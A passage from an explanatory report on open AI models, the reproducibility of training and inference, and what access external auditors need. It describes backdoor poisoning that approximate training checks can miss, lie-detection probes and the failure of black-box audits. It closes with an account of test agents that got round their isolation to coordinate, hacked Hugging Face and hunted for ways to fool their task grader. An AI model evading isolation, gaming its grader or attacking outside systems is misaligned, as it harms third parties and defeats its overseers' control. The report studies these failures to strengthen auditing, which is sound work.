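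Average scores can be predictable too. Ai2 fitted a line to the results of the four smaller Olmicro models and predicted the largest one's average to within 0.3 points. But the line was extrapolated only from 1.4 to 2.7 billion weights, and an average over many skills can rise smoothly even when one of them changes abruptly.

Pythia gives the clearest evidence that results from small models may not hold for larger ones. The link between accuracy and how common a term is was largely absent below 2.8 billion weights, so an experiment on only the smaller models would have given the wrong answer about the larger ones. The gap between these models and the frontier is much greater than the range of sizes within Pythia or Olmicro. By the usual formula, training the largest Olmicro took about 8.5 × 10²² operations, while Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, took around 450 times as many.

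Post-training is another problem, because companies now give their models long RL training as agents, and a base model with 2.7 billion weights can't do most of the tasks involved. If open post-training recipes are as far behind as Lambert believes, findings about how a model absorbs facts from its pretraining data should carry over to these models better than findings about how it learns to deceive a monitor or cheat on a long task. Even for pretraining, a result deserves more trust if it holds at several model sizes and shows a steady trend. Researchers can sometimes test a prediction from small models by checking whether a large open-weight model shows the same behaviour, although they can't repeat its training.

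### Who pays for fully open models?

Ai2's money comes largely from the estate of its founder, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, through the Fund for Science and Technology. The US National Science Foundation and Nvidia are also backing a five-year, $152 million Ai2 project, with Nvidia contributing $77 million. The project's new computing cluster began operating in May 2026.

The institute lost many of its leading researchers this year. Its chief executive, Ali Farhadi, left to work on AI at a larger scale. The board's chair, Bill Hilf, told the technology news site GeekWire that it is "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit", and that the board has to consider whether trying to keep pace is the best use of donations. He also said that work on Olmo would continue and that all programmes planned for 2026 were fully funded. By May, at least ten former staff had joined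 Microsoft, including the core of the Olmo team (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft adds more former Ai2 researchers, bolstering its Superintelligence team*). Lambert also left, and wrote of a "rebuild" at Ai2 with plenty of resources for research.

Ai2 is continuing the Olmo series with a largely different team, although reports in June suggested that it might stop training Olmo models from scratch. On 9 October, Ai2 wrote that the next Olmo, a mixture of experts with a hybrid architecture, was in pretraining. Its size and release date aren't public, but Ai2 has released the code for training such models. Olmicro, which Ai2 also trained from scratch, came out on 30 November as the first of four releases planned for that week. Its largest model has less than a tenth as many weights as the larger Olmo 3, so it doesn't show that Ai2 can still match its earlier work.

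Apertus depends on Swiss public institutions and their supercomputer, which makes it less exposed to a single donor or company. Marin has relied on computing time from Google. Nvidia has a commercial reason to support open models, because it sells more processors and depends less on a few giant customers when the market has many developers. It plans to release the first Nemotron 4 model in early 2027, with partners including Mistral and Databricks, according to IT之家's *英伟达发布Nemotron 4 Super开源模型* (2026).

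That support now looks less certain. In *Interconnects* on 14 November, Lambert called the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, a major setback for open models in the United States, although the company still has a financial interest in them. If Nvidia reduced that support, the effects would reach beyond Nemotron, because the company also provides about half the money for Ai2's largest project.

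## Three kinds of reproducibility

Developers publish training data and code so that others can repeat a model's training. But people use "reproducible" for three different claims, and each needs a different kind of release.

| Claim | What an outsider repeats | What the developer has to publish |
|---|---|---|
| The same weights give the same answer again | One prompt | The weights, so an open-weight model is enough |
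| The same recipe gives a similar model | The whole training run | The training data and code, so the model has to be fully open |
| Every training step replays to the last bit | Any step of the original run | All of that, plus the order of the data, checkpoints with the optimizer state, and software that does the arithmetic identically on every machine |

One of these claims can be true of a model when the others aren't. With suitable hardware and settings, anyone can reproduce a gpt-oss answer exactly, but nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the model's training. Outsiders with enough money can follow Olmo 3's training recipe, but they would end up with somewhat different weights.

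### Why the same prompt can give different answers

A chatbot normally draws each token at random, so it can answer the same question in different ways. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most probable token, which should give the same answer every time. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a test of this on a Qwen3 model with 235 billion weights. The company sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave "New York City".

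The differences come from rounding. A computer can store most fractions only approximately, and after every addition it rounds the result to the nearest number it can store. In the 64-bit format that most programming languages use, the order of the additions can change the total:

- **(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3.** The first sum comes out as 0.30000000000000004, and adding 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001.
- **0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3).** The first sum comes out as exactly 0.5, and adding 0.1 gives 0.6.

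Language models usually run on 16-bit numbers, which are much coarser. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 1, 0.0016 and 0.0027. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half the gap between 1 and 1.0078, so adding 1 then gives 1.0078. Starting with 1 and adding the small numbers one at a time gives 1, because each sum rounds back down.

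The order changes because servers process several people's requests together, in a batch. When the batch is large, the software can keep all of a processor's cores busy by giving each one whole sums to do. When the batch is small, this would leave some cores idle, so the software may split each sum between several cores and then add their partial results. A single core adding 1, 0.0016 and 0.0027 from left to right gets 1. If one core holds the 1 while another adds the two small numbers, the combined result is 1.0078. Real software usually keeps extra digits while it adds, which makes the rounding errors smaller, but a model does an enormous number of sums for every token.

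A model's answers to the same prompt can vary because the server batches the prompt with other people's requests, which the user doesn't control. A server that received exactly the same requests in the same batches would give exactly the same answers. People often blame the processor's cores, which work at the same time and may finish in an unpredictable order, but Thinking Machines Lab shows that this is the wrong explanation for models answering questions. When the lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on one processor, the results matched to the last bit.

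A tiny numerical difference changes the text only when two tokens are almost equally likely. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, a model on one setup gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. On another setup, "have" got 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so the model wrote a different word, and every later token depended on it.

### How much this affects test results

Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, found that varying only how busy a server was changed the model's answers to 33 of the 1,319 school maths problems in GSM8K, or 2.5%. Reasoning models are more sensitive because they write thousands of tokens before they answer, which gives them many more chances to diverge. Yuan and colleagues ran four models at a temperature of zero on 12 setups that differed in processor type, number of processors and batch size. On the 2024 AIME maths competition, the accuracy of a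 small reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the setups, compared with under 2 points for an ordinary chat model of the same size.

On a test as short as AIME, 9 points is fewer than three questions. On the much longer MATH-500, the reasoning model's standard deviation was about 1 point. The length of its answers varied a lot on both tests, which is a problem for research on shortening models' reasoning.

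The simplest remedy is to ask each question many times with random sampling, then report the average and a margin of error. For a single run at temperature zero, Yuan and colleagues recommend 32-bit arithmetic, which removed the variation on AIME and nearly all of it on MATH-500. Their software stores the weights in 16 bits to save memory but calculates in 32. Extra precision makes a changed token much less likely but still possible.

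### What identical answers cost

Batch-invariant computation does rule it out on a given machine, by adding numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. To add 1,000 numbers, for example, the software always makes three groups of 256 and one of 232, instead of dividing them evenly among however many cores are free. With such methods, Thinking Machines Lab got 1,000 identical answers to the question about Feynman.

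Deterministic inference is slower because the software can no longer choose the fastest method for each batch. In Thinking Machines Lab's test on a smaller Qwen3 model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) cut the average slowdown to 34% on a single processor for SGLang, a widely used program for running models. But when Xin and colleagues tested larger models on four processors with realistic traffic, the deterministic modes of SGLang and the competing program vLLM took between 1.6 and 10 times as long per token as the normal modes.

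A single request that needs an identical answer each time can also slow down everyone else's. According to *LLM-42* (2026), it forces the whole batch through the slower calculations and reduces the batch's output by 56%. This helps explain why commercial services rarely offer the option.

The slowdown from guaranteeing identical answers is shrinking quickly. Xin and colleagues noticed that many fast calculation methods are already batch-invariant, and that answers change because the software switches between methods as the batch changes. Their system fixes the choice in advance and takes 4% to 17% longer, although it has to be tuned for each kind of traffic. *BlockLock* (2026) instead keeps the shape of the batch fixed and takes 5% to 7% longer. If these results hold up elsewhere, speed will soon be a weak reason for hosts to turn down researchers who ask for identical answers.

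Batch invariance doesn't guarantee identical outputs on different machines. Changing the type of processor, the software version or the number of processors the model is split across may still change the order in which numbers are added. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* addresses the number of processors but not the other two causes. Exact repeats therefore require the same setup as well as the same weights. A provider of a closed model could also offer exact repeats, but only until it withdrew the model.

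### How similar are two models from the same recipe?

Training starts from random weights and takes the data in a shuffled order. A number called the seed determines both. If two runs differ only in their seed, the differences between the resulting models show how much of a model depends on chance.

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, trained Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with nine new seeds each. With the originals, that made 50 models. Models of the same size had nearly the same accuracy, apart from two of the ten largest, in which the loss had suddenly spiked during training.

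But models with the same accuracy often got different questions right. van der Wal and colleagues measured how far their answers agreed using Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c).

p is the share of questions on which two models give the same answer, and c is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. It was about 0.5 for most of training. On questions with four options, where c is about 25%, a kappa of 0.5 means the two models gave the same answer roughly 63% of the time.

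The pattern is similar in a larger model. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) trained a model with 3 billion weights three times, and its average scores were 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5. On a single test of grammar, however, the scores differed by up to 1.6 points, because averaging over many tests hides some of the variation.

Fine-tuning adds further variation. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated a fine-tuning run with different seeds and found that the variation between runs was about twice the margin of error from having only 1,000 test questions, which was 3.4 points either way. Papers usually report only the margin of error from the questions, so a difference of a few points between two training methods may be chance even when it looks significant.

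*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) found that models with the same data and safety training but different pretraining seeds also differed noticeably in which unsafe requests they refused. Their refusals had a correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.98 for models fine-tuned from the same pretraining run. A safety test of one model may therefore be a poor guide to the safety of another built from the same published recipe.

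Using the same seed doesn't solve the problem. Chang and colleagues also pretrained one of the models twice more on their own hardware, with the same starting weights and the same data in the same order. The two new models' refusals were barely more alike than those of models trained with different seeds. Only small differences in how the processors did the arithmetic could have made the two models differ. Some common calculations in training, unlike those in answering, add numbers in whatever order the cores finish. Each training step starts from the weights the last one produced, so a difference in the final digit can grow over thousands of steps.

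Developers can prevent this on a fixed set of machines. LMSYS combined batch-invariant answers with deterministic training software and ran the same reinforcement learning twice on Qwen3-8B, with identical training curves. verl's *Full Determinism for Reproducible RL Training*, the guide to another RL program, reports that the setting usually reduces training speed by 10% to 30% and recommends it only for research and debugging. A researcher who changes one thing in such a run knows that the change caused any difference in the result, but still needs several seeds to find out whether the effect is typical.

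### Reproducing a model without its data

Reproducing a model's training is harder when the developer has published only part of the recipe. DeepSeek described R1's training in a paper and released the weights, but not the training data. Hugging Face's *open-r1*, which attempts a "fully open reproduction" of the model, therefore had to supply its own data.

One of Open R1's recipes produces OpenR1-Distill-7B by supervised fine-tuning on R1's answers, a technique called distillation. DeepSeek had made small models from R1 in the same way. The recipe tests whether outsiders can copy R1's style of reasoning into a smaller model, but it requires R1 to exist already and doesn't repeat the reinforcement learning that produced R1.

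If a reproduction of the full process matched R1's scores, it would show that the published method works, but not that DeepSeek's account of its own training is complete, because a different process might reach the same scores. If the new model fell short, the cause could be the data, the random seed or a step that the paper left out. A reproduction trained on new data also probably wouldn't have any hidden flaw that came from R1's original data.

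### Why approximate checks can miss a backdoor

If an outsider retrains a fully open model and gets slightly different weights, the cause could be rounding or training data that the developer didn't disclose. This uncertainty hardly matters for most purposes, but it matters a great deal for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular phrase sets off, because they take so little data to create. Souly and colleagues needed only about 250 poisoned documents to plant one, whatever the size of the model. A model with 1 or 2 billion weights may train on 300 million documents, so fewer than one in a million would be poisoned.

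Two earlier methods check a developer's account of its training. Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning in 2021. The developer saves checkpoints during training, and a verifier repeats the training between some of them. Since rounding prevents an exact match, the verifier has to accept any result that is close enough. Proof-of-training-data, from Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud, also starts from a record of the training, and adds statistical tests. One tests whether a checkpoint does unusually well on the text the developer says it has just seen.

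These methods can catch a developer who trained on a substantially different dataset. But *Open-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) argues that the methods give only probable answers, so a few poisoned documents could go undetected. One extra document among thousands changes a training step very little, possibly by less than the difference the verifier accepts.

Checking only a sample of the steps is also risky, even if each check is perfect. Open-1B's training took 80,957 steps. If 250 poisoned documents were spread over 250 of them, a verifier who replayed 100 steps at random would miss them all about 73% of the time. A typical step has room for about 3,500 documents, so all 250 could also fit into one step, and the verifier would then miss them 99.9% of the time. To rule out a backdoor from undisclosed data, someone has to check every step exactly.

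### How Open-1B makes training repeatable

Gensyn released Open-1B in September 2026 as what it calls the first "fully auditable" model. The company published the weights, the data, the training code and a program that replays any step of pretraining on a single machine, which can be an ordinary computer. It works as follows:

1. **Fix the arithmetic.** Gensyn's library, RepOps, adds numbers in the same order on every type of processor. It also removes smaller differences between chips. To calculate a × b + c, for example, some chips round once and others twice, so RepOps always rounds twice. Apple's processors treat extremely small numbers as zero, so RepOps does this everywhere.
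2. **Fix the data.** The seed and the list of files determine one long sequence of passages, each about 4,096 tokens long. With 48 processors, the first takes passages 0, 48, 96 and so on, the second takes 1, 49, 97 and so on. A single machine can work through the same passages by itself.
3. **Fix the way processors combine their results.** Each processor computes gradients for its own passages. Within a server, the software adds them in numerical order. Between servers, it adds them in pairs, so four servers' gradients would be combined as (g₁ + g₂) + (g₃ + g₄). A single machine computes them one after another and adds them in the same pattern.
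4. **Record a hash at every step.** A hash is a short string calculated from a large amount of data, and changing even one bit of the data gives a completely different string. Open-1B's hashes cover the training text, the weights, the gradients and the optimizer state.
5. **Replay.** The auditor loads a published checkpoint, repeats the training from there and compares hashes.

Each step starts from the weights the previous step produced. If every hash matches, the published data and code must have produced the final weights, with nothing added. An undisclosed document would change the gradients, and the hashes would stop matching from that step on.

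### What exact replay costs

Open-1B has 1.61 billion weights and was trained on 400 billion tokens. Training took 29.5 days on six servers with eight H100 processors each, which would cost about $68,000 at $2 per processor-hour. Standard PyTorch software would have been 5.2 times as fast on six servers and 6.8 times as fast on one server.

Those figures understate how much exactness slows training, because Open-1B did most of its heavy arithmetic with 8-bit integers, while the PyTorch version used 16-bit numbers. With both at 16 bits, PyTorch was 8.8 times as fast on six servers and 12.2 times as fast on one. The 8-bit arithmetic saved time but seems to have made the model slightly worse, since its final loss differed from the PyTorch version's by about 0.2. None of these comparisons includes the hashes, which took another six seconds per step.

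Replaying the whole run is slow but feasible. Based on Donaghy and colleagues' measurements on one server, a single H100 would take about 15 minutes to replay a typical step and 2.4 years to replay them all. Gensyn saved a checkpoint every 100 steps, which divides the run into about 810 stretches. If 810 people with an H100 each replayed one stretch, they could check the whole run in about two days, for roughly $42,000 in total. Ordinary computers would take much longer. Donaghy and colleagues ask many independent auditors to share the work like this, but report no results from outside audits. They did compare hashes themselves when they restarted training from earlier checkpoints and repeated some steps.

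### Is Open-1B fully auditable?

The weakest point is RepOps, which Donaghy and colleagues describe as proprietary. The same library does the arithmetic in both the original training and the audit, so an error in it, or code that altered the weights, could affect both runs in the same way and the hashes would still match. Nothing suggests that it contains either, but an audit is meant to make trust in the developer unnecessary. Gensyn also has a commercial interest in the method. Its paper *Verde* explains that the company runs a marketplace for computing power and needs a way to check the work of suppliers it doesn't trust.

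An outsider could remove the concern about hidden code in RepOps by writing a separate program that follows the same rounding and ordering rules and checking that its hashes match Gensyn's. Donaghy and colleagues explain the main rules in enough detail to start writing one, but a single undocumented choice about rounding would make the hashes differ.

Open-1B is also small and not very capable. It averaged 25.4 on a set of benchmarks, compared with 31.9 for OLMo 2 1B, which was trained on ten times as much text. At the same slowdown, the final training run of Olmo 3 Think would have cost about $14 million instead of $2.75 million, and a frontier developer would have to give up far more. The audit covers only pretraining. Extending it to reinforcement learning would require the model to generate exactly the same answers during the replay, on any hardware, which goes beyond what LMSYS has shown.

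A matching replay shows how Gensyn produced this set of weights, but not how many others it tried. Because models from the same recipe vary in their safety behaviour, a developer could train several with different seeds and publish the one it liked best. Exact replay can't detect this, since every one of those models would pass the audit. But training several models would be expensive, and choosing between seeds gives a developer much less control than planting a backdoor.

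The largest gap is that knowing what a model trained on doesn't establish that the data are safe. Gensyn combined four public datasets, mostly of web pages, and relied mainly on the filtering their makers had already done. If someone had planted 250 poisoned pages on the web before those datasets were collected, Open-1B could have a backdoor and still pass every check, because Gensyn did train on those pages. An auditor can be certain only of which documents were present, out of more than 300 million, so Donaghy and colleagues go too far when they write that an auditor can be "absolutely certain which biases may be present". Finding the harmful documents still requires searching the data and retraining the model, which any fully open model allows.

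## What access an external auditor needs

A model can behave badly even if anyone can replay its training exactly. Most leading models are released without their weights or training data, but their developers can still let selected outsiders inspect them. An external auditor is someone outside a company who tests whether a model, or the company's handling of it, meets some standard. The conclusions an auditor can draw depend heavily on what the company lets them see.

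### Black, grey and white boxes

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish four kinds of access:

- **Black-box access** lets auditors send a system inputs and study its outputs.
- **Grey-box access** also shows them some of what happens inside, such as token probabilities or certain activations.
- **White-box access** covers all the weights, activations and gradients, and lets auditors fine-tune the model.
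- **Outside-the-box access** covers information about how the company built and runs the system, including its training data, code, documentation and internal test results.

Other papers define grey-box and white-box access differently. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts fine-tuning on custom data as grey-box access, and as white-box only if evaluators can also choose the loss function. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), which is about investigating incidents after they happen, counts training data as part of white-box access and a company's logs as grey-box. By that definition, people who download an open-weight model don't have full white-box access, because the developer has kept the training data. The paper acknowledges that real cases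 are often mixed like this.

When auditors report only that they had "white-box access," readers don't know exactly what the auditors could see or which methods they used. Casper and colleagues want auditors to state both.

### The argument against black-box audits

In January 2024, every publicly known outside audit of a leading model had relied on black-box access, sometimes with a little documentation. Casper and colleagues argue that this is too little for a rigorous audit. Their argument has six steps:

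1. **Queries can reveal a failure but can't rule one out.** Nobody can try more than a tiny fraction of the possible inputs.
2. **The choice of questions shapes the result.** A developer that knows the questions can also train the model to answer them well while leaving the underlying flaw in place.
3. **Outputs don't reveal causes.** Auditors can't test a filter separately from the model behind it, and a model's explanation of its answer often doesn't match how it reached the answer.
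4. **Internals make tests stronger.** Gradients show auditors which changes to an input make a harmful output more likely. Fine-tuning can bring back dangerous abilities that safety training had only hidden.
5. **Background information shows auditors where to look.** If they know what the company has already tested, they can test something else. With the training data, they can search for poisoned or illegal material.
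6. **Companies can limit the risk of leaks.** They can use secure interfaces, on-site visits and contracts.

Casper and colleagues conclude that more scrutiny requires giving auditors more access. They also warn that a weak audit can do harm by leading the public or regulators to trust a system without good reason.

Queries can't rule out a failure. The gpt-oss vocabulary allows about 10⁵³ different ten-token prompts. Suppose an auditor tries 10,000 randomly chosen prompts and sees no harmful answers. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of this would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which drops below 5% once p is more than about 0.03%, so the auditor can be fairly confident that the model fails on fewer than 3 in 10,000 prompts of the kind tested. But the test provides almost no information about a backdoor that only a particular phrase sets off.

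Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that every audit needs at least black-box access, because it provides evidence about how a system behaves in practice. An auditor who studied only the weights could miss a problem caused by a filter or a system prompt. But black-box testing can reveal such problems only if auditors test the product people use. OpenAI's API and ChatGPT, for example, can give noticeably different answers with the same model.

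The case that access to a model's internals makes attacks stronger is weaker for language models than for image models. An attacker can change every pixel of an image slightly in the direction the gradient indicates, but can't change a token slightly, because tokens are discrete. Casper and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that prompts written by people are among the most effective attacks. In the *AuditBench* tests of models with planted flaws, the best tools also worked by writing varied prompts. Gradients are still useful for finding gibberish prompts that no person would think to try. Some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were prompts that researchers first optimised on a downloadable model, so auditors of closed models can get some of the benefit of white-box access from open ones.

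Internals can also be harder to interpret than the argument implies. Casper and colleagues imagine an auditor checking whether a model panders to its users' politics. In their example, if no classifier could tell from the activations whether a user was conservative or liberal, that would be better evidence that the model doesn't pander than any number of fair answers. But a capable model can repeat what a user has just told it, so its activations must contain that information, and some classifier would almost always succeed. An auditor could learn more by changing the activations that represent the user's politics and checking whether the answer changes.

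### The 2025 auditing game

In Anthropic's auditing game, four teams examined a model that had a hidden objective. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data uncovered the objective, while the fourth, which had only API access, did not. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites this comparison.

The result supports Casper and colleagues, but the three successful teams had both the model's weights and its training data, while the fourth had only API access. Between them, the successful teams studied the model's internals with sparse autoencoders, searched the training data and tried prompts designed to expose the objective. Their success doesn't show whether the weights would have been enough without the data. This matters for open-weight models, because downloading one provides only the weights. Testing the effect of each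 would require giving some teams only the weights and others only the data. It would also help to have more than one team with only API access, since the one that failed may have been less skilled.

### Trading access for data and computing power

Goyal and colleagues measured how much auditors gain from access, and whether more data or computing power can make up for a lack of it. They simulated auditors with small neural networks, called probes, trained to carry out one audit task. They varied what each probe could access, how many queries it could make and how large it was, and ran every combination 64 times. If two combinations did equally well, an auditor could in principle substitute one for the other.

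**Measuring unfairness.** For this task, the team trained 1,650 small classifiers and asked the probes to estimate each one's fairness gap:

gap = |average prediction for group A − average prediction for group B|.

If a lender's model approves 70% of one group and 50% of another, the gap in approval rates is 0.2. With large enough probes, increasing the number of queries from 4 to 100 cut the average error in estimating such gaps by 0.04 to 0.10, while access to the classifiers' internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

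This makes sense because the gap depends only on the model's outputs, and the main difficulty is sampling enough of them. Suppose an auditor compares the lender's model's approval rates using 50 applicants from each group. If the rates are 70% and 50%, the standard error of the estimated gap is √(0.7 × 0.3/50 + 0.5 × 0.5/50), or about 0.10. With two applicants from each group it would be 0.48, which makes the estimate nearly useless. Seeing the model's activations wouldn't reduce this error, because it wouldn't add applicants to the sample.

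**Catching a developer who substitutes answers.** An auditor asks what a model decides about one person, and the developer instead returns the model's answer for a similar person who got the opposite decision. The team measured how well probes caught this, using a score called AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Take every possible pair of one manipulated answer and one honest answer, and count how often the probe gives the manipulated one a higher suspicion score:

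AUROC = (pairs ranked correctly + half the ties) / all pairs.

For example, suppose two manipulated answers score 0.9 and 0.6, and two honest ones score 0.7 and 0.2. The manipulated answer scores higher in three of the four manipulated-honest pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A perfect detector gets 1, and guessing gets 0.5.

Probes that saw only the decisions scored about 0.50, however many queries they made. A "yes" doesn't show which applicant it belongs to. The raw score behind each decision added 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer 0.06 and the first hidden layer 0.05. More queries helped only up to about 100 per model. Auditors who have downloaded a model don't face this problem when they test it, because they compute the answers themselves. They still have to find out whether the company's product uses the same model.

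To test lie detection, the team used four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion weights. Each had judged whether statements were true or false, and some had instructions to deceive. The team counted a reply as a lie if a model with such instructions misjudged a statement that it otherwise judged correctly. The probes received the question and the reply but not the instructions.

| What the simulated auditor had | Average AUROC |
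|---|---|
| 3,000 transcripts, no hidden layers | 0.90 |
| 100 transcripts, one hidden layer | 0.92 |
| 3,000 transcripts, one hidden layer | 0.98 |

One layer of activations was therefore worth more than 30 times as much data. The useful layer was the one closest to the output, and each additional layer added 0.01 or less. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. The probe used the layer's activations averaged over the whole reply and compressed to 256 numbers, so a company might be able to help auditors a great deal without handing over its weights.

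The averages hide large differences between models. The AUROC from reply text alone ranged from 0.78 for Mistral to 0.91 for Gemma. For Mistral, more transcripts could make up for the lack of access to the model's layers. A rule about access based on one model could be wrong for another.

### Why the lie detectors failed on new lies

When Goyal and colleagues tested the best-equipped probes on kinds of lie absent from the probes' training data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one of these tests, a model denied knowing something when the user stated a harmful purpose. In another, where the model chose a different answer from the one it gave under neutral conditions, the probes scored 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral, no better than guessing.

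Once the probes had been trained on about 560 transcripts, further examples improved their scores on familiar lies but slightly lowered them on new ones. Deeper access also made the results worse in some cases. The probes had probably learned details specific to one kind of lie.

The probes may also have learned to recognise the instruction to lie. The simulated auditors couldn't read that instruction, but it affects the model's activations, so a probe reading a hidden layer could have picked up traces of it. If so, the comparison between 0.92 and 0.90 overstates how much access to internals helps to catch lies the model wasn't told to tell. Safety auditors care most about those lies and are unlikely to have labelled examples of them.

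A detector with a good AUROC can also give auditors mostly false alarms when lies are rare. If 10 out of 10,000 replies are lies, a detector that catches 90% of lies and wrongly flags 5% of honest replies will flag nine lies and about 500 honest replies.

Goyal and colleagues think regulators should specify access, data and computing power together, since more of one can sometimes make up for less of another. Charnock and colleagues are more doubtful, arguing that a backdoor, for example, may be very hard to find with queries even if the auditor has the full dataset. These positions are compatible, because more queries can replace access to a model's internals when the problem shows up in ordinary outputs, as with the fairness gap, but not when it almost never does. Two of the three experiments used tiny classifiers with five inputs, and none gave the auditor weights or training data, so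 they don't show how much of one resource can replace another in audits of frontier models.

### Three levels of access and the EU Code

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice asks companies that sign it to give external evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. Charnock and colleagues report that the Code doesn't define "appropriate" concretely. The word may mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or something more innovative. The researchers propose three access levels (AL) and match each to one of those standards.

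| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Standard in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries before release, including to checkpoints and a version without safety training; raw reasoning; filters that evaluators can switch off | System prompt, sensitive topics in the training data, short statements about internal tests, details of safeguards | At least 20 business days | Best practice |
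| AL2 | Also fine-tuning on custom data, token probabilities, control of sampling, the filters' responses | Also internal test methods, tool and sampling settings | At least 20 business days | State of the art |
| AL3 | Also activations, gradients, fine-tuning with a custom loss, full access to the filters | Also a detailed breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports | More than 20 business days | More innovative |

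They suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for large jumps in capability, and AL3 when a decision to release a model depends on the results. Even AL1 gives an evaluator much more access than a customer gets. With the filters off and the raw reasoning visible, an evaluator can often tell whether a model can't do something or is only refusing to.

The access that Charnock and colleagues call best practice was uncommon in January 2026. The outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, though under the Code at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. In a week, evaluators can run existing tests but rarely have time to design new ones or repeat those that went wrong. During a longer evaluation, though, the company may change the model and release a version that nobody outside has tested.

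Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had yet tried white-box access to a closed model. They think companies could already offer AL2 without serious security risks. Their access levels are an interpretation of the Code and have no legal force. They also caution that following best practice may not be enough to comply with the Code.

Open-weight models don't fit this scheme well. Someone who downloads one can do nearly everything to the model that AL3 allows, for as long as they like. But they may not get even the AL1 information, such as the system prompt of the developer's app. They also usually get the model only on the day of release, too late for their findings to delay the release.

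### The inquiry into the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the incident, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they report that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents were mainly looking for clues about how to fool the program that scored their tasks.

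Goyal and colleagues use an inquiry at OpenAI as an example of how little authority outside investigators have. Three researchers spent six days at the company's offices with seven agreed questions to answer. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

METR's account confirms these terms but makes the access look better in some respects. The original plan was for two days. OpenAI invited the researchers back twice, each time to fill gaps they had pointed out. On the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third they received 1,196 transcripts found by a simple search for use of the message board, including some they already had. The transcripts included the models' raw reasoning. To test how complete the set was, the researchers traced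 100 randomly chosen messages back to the agents that wrote them. They estimated that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity.

The seven questions covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the hacking test itself had contributed. OpenAI added the last one. The researchers had agreed not to assess several other matters:

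- how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked and how far the breach had gone
- how the behaviour had arisen in training, and whether it was part of a wider pattern
- whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were adequate.

The inquiry also covered only a limited period. Fortune gives it as 7 to 13 July. METR writes that it began on 26 June, though almost all the transcripts came from 7 July or later. OpenAI has said that agents were using unauthorised message boards from May and went on to compromise more of its own systems after 13 July, but the inquiry covered neither.

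About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident and said its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators could therefore read what the model had done but couldn't rerun it under different conditions. For example, they found that most of the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, but they couldn't test whether the same model would have behaved well on solvable tasks.

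The investigators also had more data than they could read themselves. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, and a person would need about 50 hours to read one million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words. They relied for most of the analysis on GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model that had taken part in the attack, using about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. They caught it making errors and describing some agents' behaviour too charitably, and they couldn't rule out that it had deliberately misled them. An auditor with a large archive needs a trustworthy tool to read it, ideally one that the audited company didn't make.

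The investigators took no payment. They report that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they say so. OpenAI did limit direct quotations of the models' reasoning to thirty snippets, and it removed some information about how the main model was trained and used. METR acknowledges that it knew a difficult experience might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected its judgment when it negotiated the wording and redactions, but it stands by its conclusions.

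The inquiry was voluntary, so OpenAI could set its terms. According to Goyal and colleagues, the breach didn't trigger mandatory reporting under California's law on frontier AI, which covers a narrow set of incidents involving death, injury or catastrophic risk.

### What the weights would not have revealed

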